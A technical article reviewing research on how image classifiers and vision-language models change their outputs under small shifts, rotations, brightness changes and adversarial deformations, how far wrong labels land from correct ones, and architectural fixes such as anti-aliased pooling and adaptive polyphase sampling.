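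Each photograph got one shift that didn't depend on the network, so no search took place. Azulay and Weiss also wanted to know whether the changed labels were near ties, so they measured how far the probability of the original top label moved. With crops, it moved by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. That average could come from moderate changes in every photograph or large changes in a few, so it doesn't show how many of the changed labels were near ties.

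Shifman and Weiss repeated the count on newer networks, using the same crop shifts as the golf ball example and again testing 1,000 validation photographs. The table shows how often the output stayed the same after a one-pixel shift. OpenCLIP, a public counterpart of CLIP, was trained on about two billion captioned images.

| Network | Label kept, random shift | Label kept, worst shift | Nearest image kept, random shift | Nearest image kept, worst shift |
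|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |

A random one-pixel shift changed 5.5% of ResNet-50's labels, close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss found for one of their versions. The rate for DINOv2 was 2.4%, so there has been progress. But more training data doesn't guarantee a lower rate, since OpenCLIP was no steadier than ResNet-50 despite its very large training set.

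Comparing the 2.4% with DINOv2's 6.5% for the worst shift suggests that if any allowed shift changes a photograph's label, a little over a third of them do. Raising the shift size from one pixel to nine lowered DINOv2's worst-case robustness from 93.5% to 84.2%, but its consistency only from 97.6% to 95.9%. Most of the extra drop in worst-case robustness presumably comes from having many more shifts to choose from.

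### Why "40%" is not a rate of label changes

Shifman and Weiss's headline figure is that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the output for about 40% of images. This figure refers to the last column of the table. Before a network outputs a label, it turns the image into a list of several hundred to about two thousand numbers, called a representation. To test its stability, Shifman and Weiss compared each image's representation with those of about 1,300 other photographs from the same category and noted which was most similar. They then shifted the image and repeated the comparison. With DINOv2, at least one shift changed the most similar photograph for 37.6% of images.

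The nearest photograph changes much more easily than the label. Among 1,300 photographs of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar to the one being tested. If the two closest are at distances of 0.500 and 0.501, a tiny change in the representation is enough to swap them. Both show golf balls, so the label stays the same. The label changes only if the representation moves far enough to favour another category, which usually takes a larger change.

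The 40% is also a worst-case figure. With a random shift, DINOv2's nearest photograph changed 15% of the time. These numbers matter for image search and other systems that use the representation directly, but the 2.4% and 6.5% figures are more relevant to someone who only needs the label.

### Camera shake and turned objects

Shifting a crop only simulates camera movement, because every pixel moves by the same amount and nothing blurs. Researchers have also tested real movement by flying a drone around 460 objects from 23 ImageNet categories, including telephones, hats and teapots. The drone hovered at eight positions around each object and took 30 pictures at each. The pictures from one position differ slightly because of camera shake and motion blur, and each new position shows another side of the object.

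The researchers then asked paid participants whether pairs of these pictures were the same image and whether they showed the same object. For camera shake, participants said the image was the same 72% of the time and the object was the same 92% of the time. For a change of viewpoint, the figures were 7.5% and 82%, so people usually noticed that the object had turned but still recognised it.

A change can count as "small" because people can't see it, which is the standard ADef is designed to meet, or because people see it but still recognise the object, as with turned objects and 30-degree rotations. If the first label was right, a changed label is a mistake under either standard, but the two kinds of mistake support different conclusions. An error after an invisible change means that the classifier responds to something people don't perceive, while an error after a visible change may only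 mean that it was trained on too few images of the object from that angle, such as telephones from behind.

The researchers tested three older convolutional networks on pairs that participants had judged to show the same object, starting from pictures that the networks classified correctly. On average, the networks still classified 73.7% of the shaken pictures and 47.2% of the turned objects correctly. When the researchers searched just five real photographs each time for the most damaging one, accuracy fell much further, to 51.3% and 33.0%.

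Camera shake alone changed about a quarter of the correct labels, far more than any one-pixel crop shift. A hovering drone shifts the picture by more than a pixel and adds blur, and its pictures may also have differed from the ImageNet pictures the networks were trained on. Training on drone pictures of other objects from the same categories, taken from every side, raised accuracy to 87.1% for shaken pictures and 79.1% for turned objects. This suggests that much of the weakness, but not all, came from a lack of similar training pictures. Symmetric objects such as bottles and bowls caused fewer errors than telephones and radios, which look different from behind.

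### Questions about pictures

Vision-language models answer questions, so a changed answer doesn't always mean that the model identifies the object differently. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. The study calculated the probability of each option and took the highest as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one. This way, nobody has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and no words are chosen at random.

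The table below shows results for Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest Qwen3-VL model in the test, which answered 61.7% of the questions correctly on the original images. The middle column gives the share of altered images for which the answer changed, and the last column gives the share of original images whose answer changed under at least one setting.

| Change | Settings per image | Answers changed | Images affected at least once |
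|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift of 4 to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Padding or cropping by 4 to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Shrinking to 90% and resizing back | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Rotation of 30 degrees | 2 | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Printed text naming another option | up to 3 | 19.2% | 23.9% |

The changes must be concentrated in certain images, because at least one of the eight shifts changes the answer on only 16.8% of images. If each shift had an independent 6.2% chance of changing the answer, that figure would be about 40%. On an affected image, about three of the eight shifts change the answer on average. The 16.8% is close to the 19% that Rosenfeld and colleagues found for the much larger GPT-4o, also using eight cyclic shifts of the same size range.

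Overall accuracy reflects almost none of these changes. In one run with 27,944 shifted images, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became right, so accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points, although roughly 6% of the answers had changed.

Wani and colleagues also report that 37.6% of images were affected by at least one change of any kind. This total includes the printed text, phrases such as "Answer is B" that never named the option the model had already chosen. Printed instructions test whether a model follows text in an image, which has little to do with moving pixels. The share for geometric changes alone must lie between 16.9% and 37.6%.

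Larger models weren't steadier. Gemma-3-12B answered more questions correctly than Gemma-3-4B (53% against 47%), but shifts changed 14.5% of its answers, compared with 9.7% for the smaller model. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the total share of affected images was 37.6% for the 2-billion-parameter model, 47.6% for the 4-billion and 39.7% for the 8-billion. Wani and colleagues suggest that larger models draw sharper but more fragile boundaries between answers. Smaller models may also be steady partly because they mostly ignore the picture, which would make them often wrong as well. The steadiest model in the test, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, got only 33% of the questions right. The evidence that larger models are less steady is weaker than the evidence that they are no steadier, and all of it comes from models of up to 32 billion parameters.

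Some of the changed answers may be correct because the layout changed, as in Rosenfeld's test. To check this, Wani's group gave Qwen3-VL-2B 100 images from another dataset, altered in ways that leave everything in place. Blurring changed 8.0% of the answers, JPEG compression 7.4%, random noise 2.9%, and changes in brightness and contrast at most 1.8%. Blurring and compression don't move objects from left to right, so altered layouts are unlikely to explain most of the instability.

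### Brightness, long reasoning and repeated runs

One of the larger tests of recent commercial models uses brightness instead of movement. It doesn't test deformations, but it gives some idea of how steady these models are when an image barely changes. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) brightened or darkened the pictures in physics questions by about half an exposure step (roughly 40% more light or 30% less). The difference is visible when the pictures are side by side, but it doesn't affect the physics.

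GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 9.6% of questions and Claude Opus 4.8 on 21.7%, although both answered more than 91% of the original questions correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer on 47.6% and Gemma-3-12B on 62.4%. Each question had 15 randomly drawn versions, and the percentages appear to count questions whose answer changed at least once, so they are closer to worst-case figures than to the chance that a single photograph gets a different answer.

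A bigger problem with the two commercial figures is that language models often generate words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question about an identical image differently on a second try. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which concerns tests of model behaviour and not images, distinguishes "sampling stability", meaning agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, from "perturbation stability", meaning agreement between versions that differ in irrelevant details. A test of small image changes needs to measure sampling stability in order to interpret perturbation stability.

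Jung's group controlled this well for the models with public weights. They always took the most probable next word, and when they repeated one complete setting, all 1,040 outputs were identical. They don't describe a repeat test for the comparison with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

With 15 tries per question, even a small chance of a random change can affect many questions. If a model had a 0.7% chance of changing its answer on each try for reasons unrelated to the image, about 10% of questions would show at least one change. A 1.6% chance would produce about 22%. Random variation between runs could therefore account for both commercial figures. It probably doesn't explain all of the instability, since the controlled models were also unstable, but the comparison can't show how much is due to exposure.

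Qwen3-VL-8B's 47.6% can't be random variation, but it is far higher than the 1.8% or less that Wani's group found for brightness changes in a smaller related model. Some of the gap comes from giving each question 15 tries. With an independent 1.8% chance of a change on each try, about 24% of questions would be affected. The task also matters, because Jung's group let the models write long chains of reasoning, where an early change of wording can lead to a different conclusion. In one example about a robot, the model wrote the same text for both versions of an image until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. It then predicted different actions. Among the words where pairs of texts first diverged, or diverged again after the researchers realigned them, 93% were close calls, with less than 30 percentage points between the two most probable options.

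Jung and colleagues also tested one geometric change, rotating medical images by 1.5 to 4 degrees to mimic a slightly misaligned detector. At least one rotation in this range changed Qwen3-VL-8B's answer for 57% of 192 questions and Gemma-3-12B's for 63% of 200. The group had removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, so the remaining questions depended more on the image than usual.

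### Right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a test for newer models whose main requirement is consistency. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, some with images. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions, and the researchers ran 18 models from leading companies on them several times.

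On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. To pass a family, a model had to answer all four versions correctly on each of four tries. The same five models passed 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would pass only about 61% of families, because it would need to get all 16 answers right. As with the shifted images, the failures are concentrated in certain questions.

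The gap was much wider for some other models. Among 12 that the researchers compared in more detail, the lowest-scoring model consistently passed 18.6% of families. Yet each of the 12 answered every version correctly at least once in four tries for at least 98.5% of families, so most of these failures weren't due to a complete lack of ability.

These scores aren't error rates for everyday questions, because Kelly's group kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and they favoured failures that people would find surprising. The exam also combines variation between runs with variation between versions, and the versions are new questions, not slightly moved copies of the same picture. Still, it shows that even very accurate models can be unreliable on questions this simple. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers,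 and giving the models more time to reason helped far less there than on text and symbols. That would make sense if many of the errors arise when the model first encodes the image, before it starts reasoning.

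## How far the new label lies from the old one

Well-known adversarial examples tend to pair very different labels, such as stAdv's change from "mountain bike" to "goldfish". Researchers often choose such labels on purpose. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) points out that on ImageNet, a search for any wrong label can end in "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog for another. To get more striking mistakes, it introduces a search aimed at the label with the lowest probability for the original image, which might be "airplane" for a photograph of a dog. People who have mostly seen the striking examples will probably overestimate how different the new label usually is from the old one.

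### Distance on a category tree

A common way to measure how unrelated two labels are is to climb a tree of categories from both of them until the paths meet. The meeting point is their lowest shared ancestor, and the distance is its height above the labels. Here are three branches of a simplified tree:

- Yorkshire terrier → terrier → dog → mammal → animal → physical object
- cocker spaniel → spaniel → dog → mammal → animal → physical object
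- teapot → pot → kitchen utensil → implement → artefact → physical object

The closest shared category for the terrier and the spaniel is "dog", two steps up, so their distance is 2. For the terrier and the teapot it is "physical object", so their distance is 5. Another breed of terrier would be at distance 1 from the first.

WordNet's branches differ in length, and researchers handle this in different ways. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts the steps along the whole path from one label to the other. A cruder method is to check whether the new label still belongs to a chosen category, such as "canine". Distances from different trees aren't comparable. Any distance also needs a baseline, because a wrong label drawn at random will sometimes be close to the old one.

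### Where the label lands when nobody chooses it

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) started with 19,025 photographs that five convolutional networks and two vision transformers all classified correctly. They altered the pixels of each photograph to make one model give a selected wrong label, then showed the result to the other models. They collected 289,244 adversarial examples that also fooled a second model, many of them made from the same photographs. They did not use the second model when altering the pixels, so its wrong label was a by-product.

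In 71.1% of cases, the new label was among the second model's top five labels for the original photograph. The correct label ranked first, so the new label in these cases was one of the four ranked second to fifth. A label picked at random from the 999 wrong ones would be among those four 0.4% of the time. The second- and third-ranked labels alone accounted for 59.6%.

The next table shows how often the new label stayed in the same category as the old one. The chance column gives the share that would stay if every wrong label were equally likely.

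| Category of the original label | Labels in category | Stayed in category | Chance | Landed in original top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% | 71.6% |
| Garments | 24 | 23.4% | 2.3% | 70.7% |
| Buildings | 14 | 19.3% | 1.3% | 76.5% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

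The canine figure looks the most impressive partly because ImageNet has so many dog breeds that a random label would often be a canine. Canines stayed in their category about 6.6 times as often as they would by chance, while hoofed mammals did so about 28 times as often. Dogs also made up 18% of the adversarial examples but only 13% of the photographs. Without the canines, the share landing in the top five would still be about 70%, so they don't explain the overall result.

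Mechanisms are the clearest exception. Their new labels fell outside the category almost as often as random labels would, yet nearly two-thirds were in the model's original top five. So a label can be close in the model's ranking and far away on the tree. The tree sorts things by meaning, and man-made objects with related meanings needn't look alike. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) gives the example of a mixing bowl, a utensil, that was relabelled as "eggnog", a drink. Photographs of eggnog nearly always show it in some kind of bowl. The paper also gives the example of brain coral and jackfruit, which are far apart on the tree but have similar surface patterns.

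To get many examples that transferred between models, Ozbulak's group let one of their two attacks change each pixel value by up to 38/255, about 15% of the full range and 19 times the usual limit for ImageNet. It's hard to say which way this biases the result. Strong noise might hide the details that distinguish breeds, which would favour near labels, but it also gives the search more room to push the label far away. The other attack had no per-pixel limit and tried to keep the total change small, although the group set it to produce strong examples. Its results were nearly the same, with 70.5% of new labels in the top five and 83.2% of canines still labelled as canines.

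### Compared with ordinary mistakes

Classifiers' mistakes on unaltered photographs provide another baseline. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) used iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, with 1,010 species arranged in a biological tree. Two species are at distance 1 if they share a genus, 2 if they share only a family, and 3 if they share only an order. An oak and a beetle, which belong to different kingdoms, are at the maximum distance of 7.

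The group tested a convolutional network it had trained to resist small pixel changes. Without an attack, the network named the right species for 31.4% of the photographs, and its wrong answers were on average 3.2 levels away from the right one. An untargeted pixel attack cut accuracy to 12.3%, but the average distance was still 3.2. That average includes photographs the network had already got wrong, which could hide a change, but the average for the newly wrong answers alone also works out to about 3.2. Given the sizes of the groups in the tree, a wrong species chosen at random would be about 5.5 levels away. The attack therefore caused many more mistakes, but they were about as severe as those the network already made.

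Two more networks, trained to resist larger changes, showed almost the same pattern. The average distance was 3.44 both before and after the attack for one, and fell from 3.76 to 3.71 for the other. However, all three networks were adversarially trained and misclassified most photographs even before the attack, so an ordinary, more accurate classifier might behave differently.

In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) tested an ordinary network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs whose 100 labels form 20 groups of five. On unaltered images, 33.7% of the network's wrong labels were in the right group. After an untargeted attack, 36.8% were, compared with about 4% by chance. The paper's accuracy figures for the same attack imply a lower share, about 25%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both figures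 are well above chance, so the wrong labels tend to be nearer the right one than random labels would be. But most still fall outside the right group, and a person would find many of them odd.

How far the label moves also depends on when the search stops. Mopuri and colleagues compared several pixel attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. DeepFool, which ADef builds on, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It never pushed the original label below third place, and it nearly always swapped the top two. Attacks that keep raising the loss for a fixed number of steps pushed the original label much further down the ranking and produced new labels further from it in meaning.

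Attacks that add one fixed pattern to every photograph also tended to produce more distant labels. With one such pattern, the network GoogLeNet used only 17% of the labels to classify all 50,000 validation photographs. The pattern seems to push very different pictures towards the same few labels.

Near labels probably come first because related classes tend to be close together inside the network. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) found a strong correlation between the distances separating classes in ResNet-50's internal representations and their distances on the WordNet tree. If spaniels are the terrier's closest neighbours in those representations, a search for any wrong label will usually reach a spaniel long before an unrelated class such as a teapot.

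### Distant labels on demand

An untargeted search takes whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. Jeanneret and colleagues designed attacks that make the easy ones useless. The first leaves every wrong label closer than a chosen distance out of the loss, so the search gains nothing by raising the score of a close relative. Another works on whole groups. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

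P(order) = sum of P(species), over all species in that order.

The attack is designed to make the classifier predict a different order, so moving probability between species in the same order doesn't help. To save computing time, it approximates each order's score by the highest score of any species in that order.

These group attacks raised the average distance of the newly wrong labels by 0.86 to 1.67 levels, depending on the level of the tree they targeted, but they changed fewer labels than the standard attack. The researchers then combined one of them with AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks used as a standard test, and aimed it at changing the order. Against the network from the first experiment, the average distance rose to 4.3, while accuracy fell to 16.7% instead of 12.3%. Evidently, some photographs that an untargeted attack can cause the network to mislabel can't be pushed this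 far, at least within the same limit on pixel changes. The network's training to resist attacks may partly explain this.

Ma and colleagues attacked the ordinary network using 1,000 random test images. For each image, they tried the labels outside the correct group one at a time until the attack produced one. It succeeded on all 1,000, even when no pixel value could change by more than 4/255. Against an adversarially trained network, with a limit of 8/255, the attack failed on about a quarter of the images. Because the search stopped at the first success, the result shows that the attack could make the ordinary network give some distant label for each image, but not that it could produce every distant label.

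Deformations can also reach distant labels. In its main ImageNet test, ADef targeted only the network's second-ranked label, so the new labels were close to the old ones in the ranking by design. But Alaifari and colleagues also show a photograph that ADef deformed until ResNet-101 gave it the label it had originally ranked last of 1,000. In other examples, ADef reached the label originally ranked 50th. The researchers don't report how often such searches succeed.

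To make the network label a handwritten 9 as a 4, ADef needed a deformation whose largest displacement was 0.57 pixels. For the same 9, the label 7 took 1.15 pixels, 0 took 2.37 and 1 took 2.53. A 9 looks a lot like a 4, so it makes sense that this change needed the smallest deformation. This is only one digit, but it fits the idea that distant labels can be reached with larger deformations.

stAdv always aims at a chosen label, and on CIFAR-10 it nearly always reached it. Six of the ten labels in that collection are animals and four are vehicles, so more than half of all possible changes cross from one group to the other. Unless Xiao and colleagues mostly picked targets on the same side, which nothing in their description suggests, deformations must have carried many images across. With so few labels and such small images, though, CIFAR-10 may be a poor guide to ImageNet.

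*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why distant labels are so easy to reach. For each label, the researchers consider all possible images to which a network gives that label with more than 90% probability. Most of these images look like noise to a person. The researchers sample them by adjusting random noise until the network is confident in the label, and estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in.

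A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs from one category vary in only about 10 to 20 directions, while the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to that category vary in about 3,060. This second set extends in nearly every direction, so almost any image lies close to it. Salvatore's group illustrate this with a simplified model that treats the set as an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from a few to 3,072, its average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. The squared distance between two random images is about 512. The group also compared 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool.

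This is still a hypothesis, supported by a correlation and a simplified model, and it concerns unrestricted pixel changes. A deformation can only use colours already in the picture, so some labels that a pixel attack reaches easily may be much further away for ADef. The experiments still broadly agree that untargeted attacks tend to produce a near label and that targeted ones can usually reach a distant label, at least when the network has had no adversarial training. A check against the scene would therefore miss many untargeted changes, since a spaniel is as plausible on a sofa as a terrier.

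### Deformations and vision-language models

Both large studies of label distance, by Ozbulak's group and Jeanneret's group, changed pixel values. No published study appears to have measured label distance for deformations. Azulay and Weiss, and Shifman and Weiss, count how often a shift changes the label, but not how far the new label is from the old one. That distance would be easy to measure, because anyone who runs such a test already has both labels for every image and only needs to look them up on the tree.

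Untargeted deformations will probably also produce labels that are mostly near the old one. Sub-pixel deformations are almost a kind of pixel change, and a fixed one-pixel shift isn't chosen to produce a particular label. The effect of large rotations is harder to predict, because an object at an unusual angle can have the outline of something unrelated.

There also seems to be no such measurement for vision-language models under attack. The closest study, *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024), examines ordinary mistakes by 75 models, 39 of them trained with language as well as images. Models whose wrong labels on ImageNet were closer to the right ones on the tree also did better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as sketches. This held for both types of model, while ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of that performance when the two types were compared. The result suggests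 label distance is worth measuring in these models, but it doesn't show which labels they switch to when someone alters the image.

*Break the Visual Perception* (2024) attacks vision-language models, including LLaVA, with altered images. It measures the damage with CLIP, which scores how well the model's new caption fits the picture. A low score means the caption no longer describes the image well, but it doesn't show where the wrong answer falls on a category tree. To place it there, a researcher would first have to assign each free-text answer to a category, and some answers, such as "a small animal on a rug", fit several levels of the tree.

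## Why a small shift changes the output, and what reduces the effect

Shifting an image by one pixel sometimes changes a convolutional network's label, though in theory it shouldn't. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to networks skipping positions as they shrink the image, and to training photographs that mostly show the object in the middle of the frame at a standard size.

### Skipped positions

A filter's responses at all positions form a grid called a feature map, and when the picture shifts, the responses shift with it. Many networks end by averaging each feature map over all its positions (global pooling). A shift doesn't change this average, except for effects at the border. Such a network would therefore produce the same output for any picture and its shifted copy if it computed every response at every position, even if nothing in the training photographs resembled the picture.

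Most networks don't do this because it would take too much computing. They shrink the feature maps several times, often by keeping only every second position in each direction. The spacing between the kept positions is the stride, and the strides of successive layers multiply to give the network's total stride. Azulay and Weiss give a total stride of 60 for Inception-ResNet-v2. Exact invariance holds only for shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one shift in 3,600.

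Skipping positions does no harm if the feature map varies slowly enough. By the sampling theorem, samples fully determine a signal if there are at least two for each cycle of its fastest variation. A stride of 2 therefore preserves patterns that take more than four pixels to repeat. Black and white stripes one pixel wide repeat every two pixels, so a stride of 2 picks up only the black ones or only the white ones, depending on where it starts. This distortion is called aliasing, and it also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards (Zhang, 2019, *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*).

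Azulay and Weiss use the theorem to prove when global pooling gives invariance. Write r(u) for the response at position u, and u₁, u₂ and so on for the positions that the stride keeps. If the map varies slowly enough, the kept responses determine all the others through a fixed blending pattern B:

r(u) = Σ B(u − uᵢ) · r(uᵢ), summed over the kept positions.

Adding up both sides over every position u gives

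sum of all responses = K × sum of the kept responses,

where K is the total of the blending pattern. The left side doesn't change when the picture moves, so the right side can't change either. The proof also covers some deformations, in which separate regions of the image move by different amounts, as long as the area that each response depends on lies within one region.

A filter that responds only when a dimple is exactly in the centre of its view doesn't meet the condition, because its feature map has a sharp spike that a stride of 2 either samples or skips. A filter that responds more broadly can meet it, because the total of its sampled responses can stay the same after a shift even though the individual responses change.

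To test how closely trained networks meet the condition, Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the output of intermediate layers and shifted the input by one pixel. The predicted label changed less than 5% of the time for early layers, and more often for deeper ones. In the last layers of the two more modern networks, some features responded to an object in one position but not after it moved.

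### Why blurring doesn't fully solve it

The textbook remedy is to blur a signal before sampling it, which removes variation too fast for the coarser grid to capture. This works perfectly in a system that only adds values and multiplies them by fixed numbers. But neural networks also contain nonlinear steps, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Azulay and Weiss show how such a step affects two spikes, one pixel apart. Their blur replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood, with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1.

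| Signal | At the start | After the blur | Every second value kept | After subtracting 5 and replacing negatives with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike in fourth place | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 0 4 4 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Spike in third place | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Sums | 1 and 1 | 16 and 16 | 8 and 8 | 0 and 1 |

The blur works, since both sums are 8 after sampling. The ReLU then removes all of one signal but only part of the other. The signals in the last column are identical to those produced by sampling the original spikes without blur. (The paper prints the last sum as 6, which omits the subtraction, but the conclusion stands.)

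The sums would agree if the network subtracted 5 and clipped before sampling, because each signal would keep a single 1. But that 1 would again be a sharp spike, which the next stride could skip. Whether a blurred network is stable therefore depends on the numbers it learns, such as the 5 in this example.

### Fixed patches

Transformers have a similar problem because their patch grid stays fixed when the picture moves. Counting pixels from zero, the second 16-pixel patch in a row holds pixels 16 to 31. After the picture shifts one pixel to the right, that patch holds what used to be pixels 15 to 30. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) note in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* that the same picture can yield different sets of patches, depending on where the grid falls. A 16-pixel grid has 16 possible positions in each direction, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 sets, so only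 one whole-pixel shift in 256 reproduces the original set. Even then, the patches are in new grid positions, so the model adds different position markers to them.

*Alias-Free ViT* points out that cutting an image into patches is mathematically the same as applying filters with a stride equal to the patch width. Patching therefore causes the same sampling problem, with a stride of 16 in a single step. Some later transformers, such as Swin, also group patches into fixed windows and merge neighbouring patches between layers, which adds more grids that don't move with the picture.

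### Centred objects of standard size

A network could still learn to be stable, because its filters could become broad enough to satisfy the sampling theorem, and the random crops used in standard training show it each object in many positions. Azulay and Weiss argue that the network learns this invariance only for images that resemble its training photographs, because the training loss doesn't penalize instability on other images.

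The training photographs are quite uniform. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of Tibetan terriers in ImageNet by hand and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the dog's face. Other categories also had preferred positions and sizes. They call this photographer's bias, because people point the camera at their subject and fill the frame with it. A network can classify such photographs perfectly even if it is invariant only within a narrow range of positions and sizes.

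To test this explanation, Azulay and Weiss scored how typical each of 1,000 validation photographs was by its similarity to the ten training photographs most like it. They measured similarity by correlating the outputs of ResNet-50's second-to-last layer. A close-up of a dog scored high, while a distant dog among other objects scored low. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones almost 30% of the time. All the test images were ordinary crops, so unusual black borders can't explain the difference. Three different networks showed nearly the same pattern, as one would expect if the cause lies in the photographs they share.

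Near ties might partly explain why unusual pictures are less stable. An unusual picture probably has a smaller gap between its two highest scores, so the same small change in its scores would change its label more often. The average change in probability was also larger for unusual pictures, but this doesn't rule out near ties, because a probability near 50% moves much more than one near 99% for the same change in score. Both explanations predict this instability, and both may be right.

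Training on more varied images only partly helps. Azulay and Weiss trained networks on CIFAR-10 images that were either shrunk and placed on a black background or enlarged and cropped. Each network became more stable mainly for the kind and size of image it had trained on. They found no sign that the networks had learned a general rule about shifts.

Aliasing makes the output depend on position, but training suppresses that dependence for familiar pictures. Azulay and Weiss also trained a CIFAR-10 network that never skips a position. It was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for objects at sizes absent from its training data, and was about as accurate as the ordinary version, at roughly 80%. So photographer's bias needn't cause instability under shifts when there is no aliasing, although an unusual picture may still get the wrong label.

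Such a network would need a great deal of computation for full-sized photographs. For a network with five groups of layers, Zhang estimates that removing the strides would multiply the computation in the second to fifth groups by 4, 16, 64 and 256. Most fixes therefore try to keep the strides and make the output less sensitive to shifts.

### Blur before sampling

Before Zhang's work, engineers mostly saw blurring as an alternative to max-pooling, a popular method that shrinks a feature map by keeping the largest value in each small block. Average-pooling, which blurs, had given lower accuracy than max-pooling. Zhang realised that max-pooling consists of two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then skipping positions, and that a blur could be added between them.

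For example, max-pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in blocks of two gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one place, with the end value wrapping around, changes the output to 1, 1, 1, 1. Adding a blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ between taking the maximum and subsampling gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. These outputs still differ, but much less, and both add up to 3, compared with 2 and 4 without the blur.

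Zhang retrained several ImageNet networks with these blurs and measured how often two randomly shifted crops of a photograph got the same label. For ResNet-50, the strongest blur raised this consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%, which removed about a fifth of the disagreements. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, although blurring discards information. ResNet-101, which has about twice as many layers, reached only 89.8% consistency without a blur. The blur also reduced label changes under small rotations by 17%. The strongest blur that Zhang timed added only about 12% to the running time on a small network.

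This takes little compute and reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it, as the example with the two spikes would suggest. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the labels for small photographs on a black canvas, and up to 20% for atypical photographs with ordinary crops.

Zhang also let training adjust the blur's weights, starting from the fixed values. On CIFAR-10, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%, while accuracy stayed about the same. Training could have kept the more stable filter but moved away from it, which supports the view that ordinary training does little to encourage stability.

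### Exact invariance to wrap-around shifts

Another repair is to choose which positions to keep based on the values in the picture. With a stride of 2, a network can keep either the even or the odd positions. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) describes adaptive polyphase sampling, which computes both sets and keeps the one with the larger overall magnitude. If the picture moves by one pixel, the two sets swap places, but the network still keeps the same values. In the example with the two spikes, it would always keep the set that contains the spike. The method doesn't need blurring, though blurring can still improve accuracy.

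Rojas-Gomez and colleagues apply the idea to transformers. Their model tries every position of the patch grid and keeps the one that maximises a chosen score. It handles windows and merged patches in much the same way. It also measures distances between patches as if the image's opposite edges touched. With these changes, four transformer designs reached 100% consistency with competitive accuracy.

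These guarantees apply only to cyclic shifts by whole pixels. A moving camera rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023, *Alias-Free Convnets*), and a half-pixel shift is enough to change the values the network selects from.

Their own network is designed to remove aliasing at every step, including the nonlinear ones. The sharp corner in a ReLU creates arbitrarily fast variation, so no grid is fine enough to record its output. Squaring a wave, by contrast, can at most double its frequency. Michaeli's group therefore replaced the network's nonlinear function with

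a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²,

and let training choose the three coefficients. The network moves to a finer grid, applies this function, filters out whatever is too fast for the original grid, and then returns to it. They prove that the final output doesn't change under any cyclic shift, including fractions of a pixel, if the interpolation is ideal.

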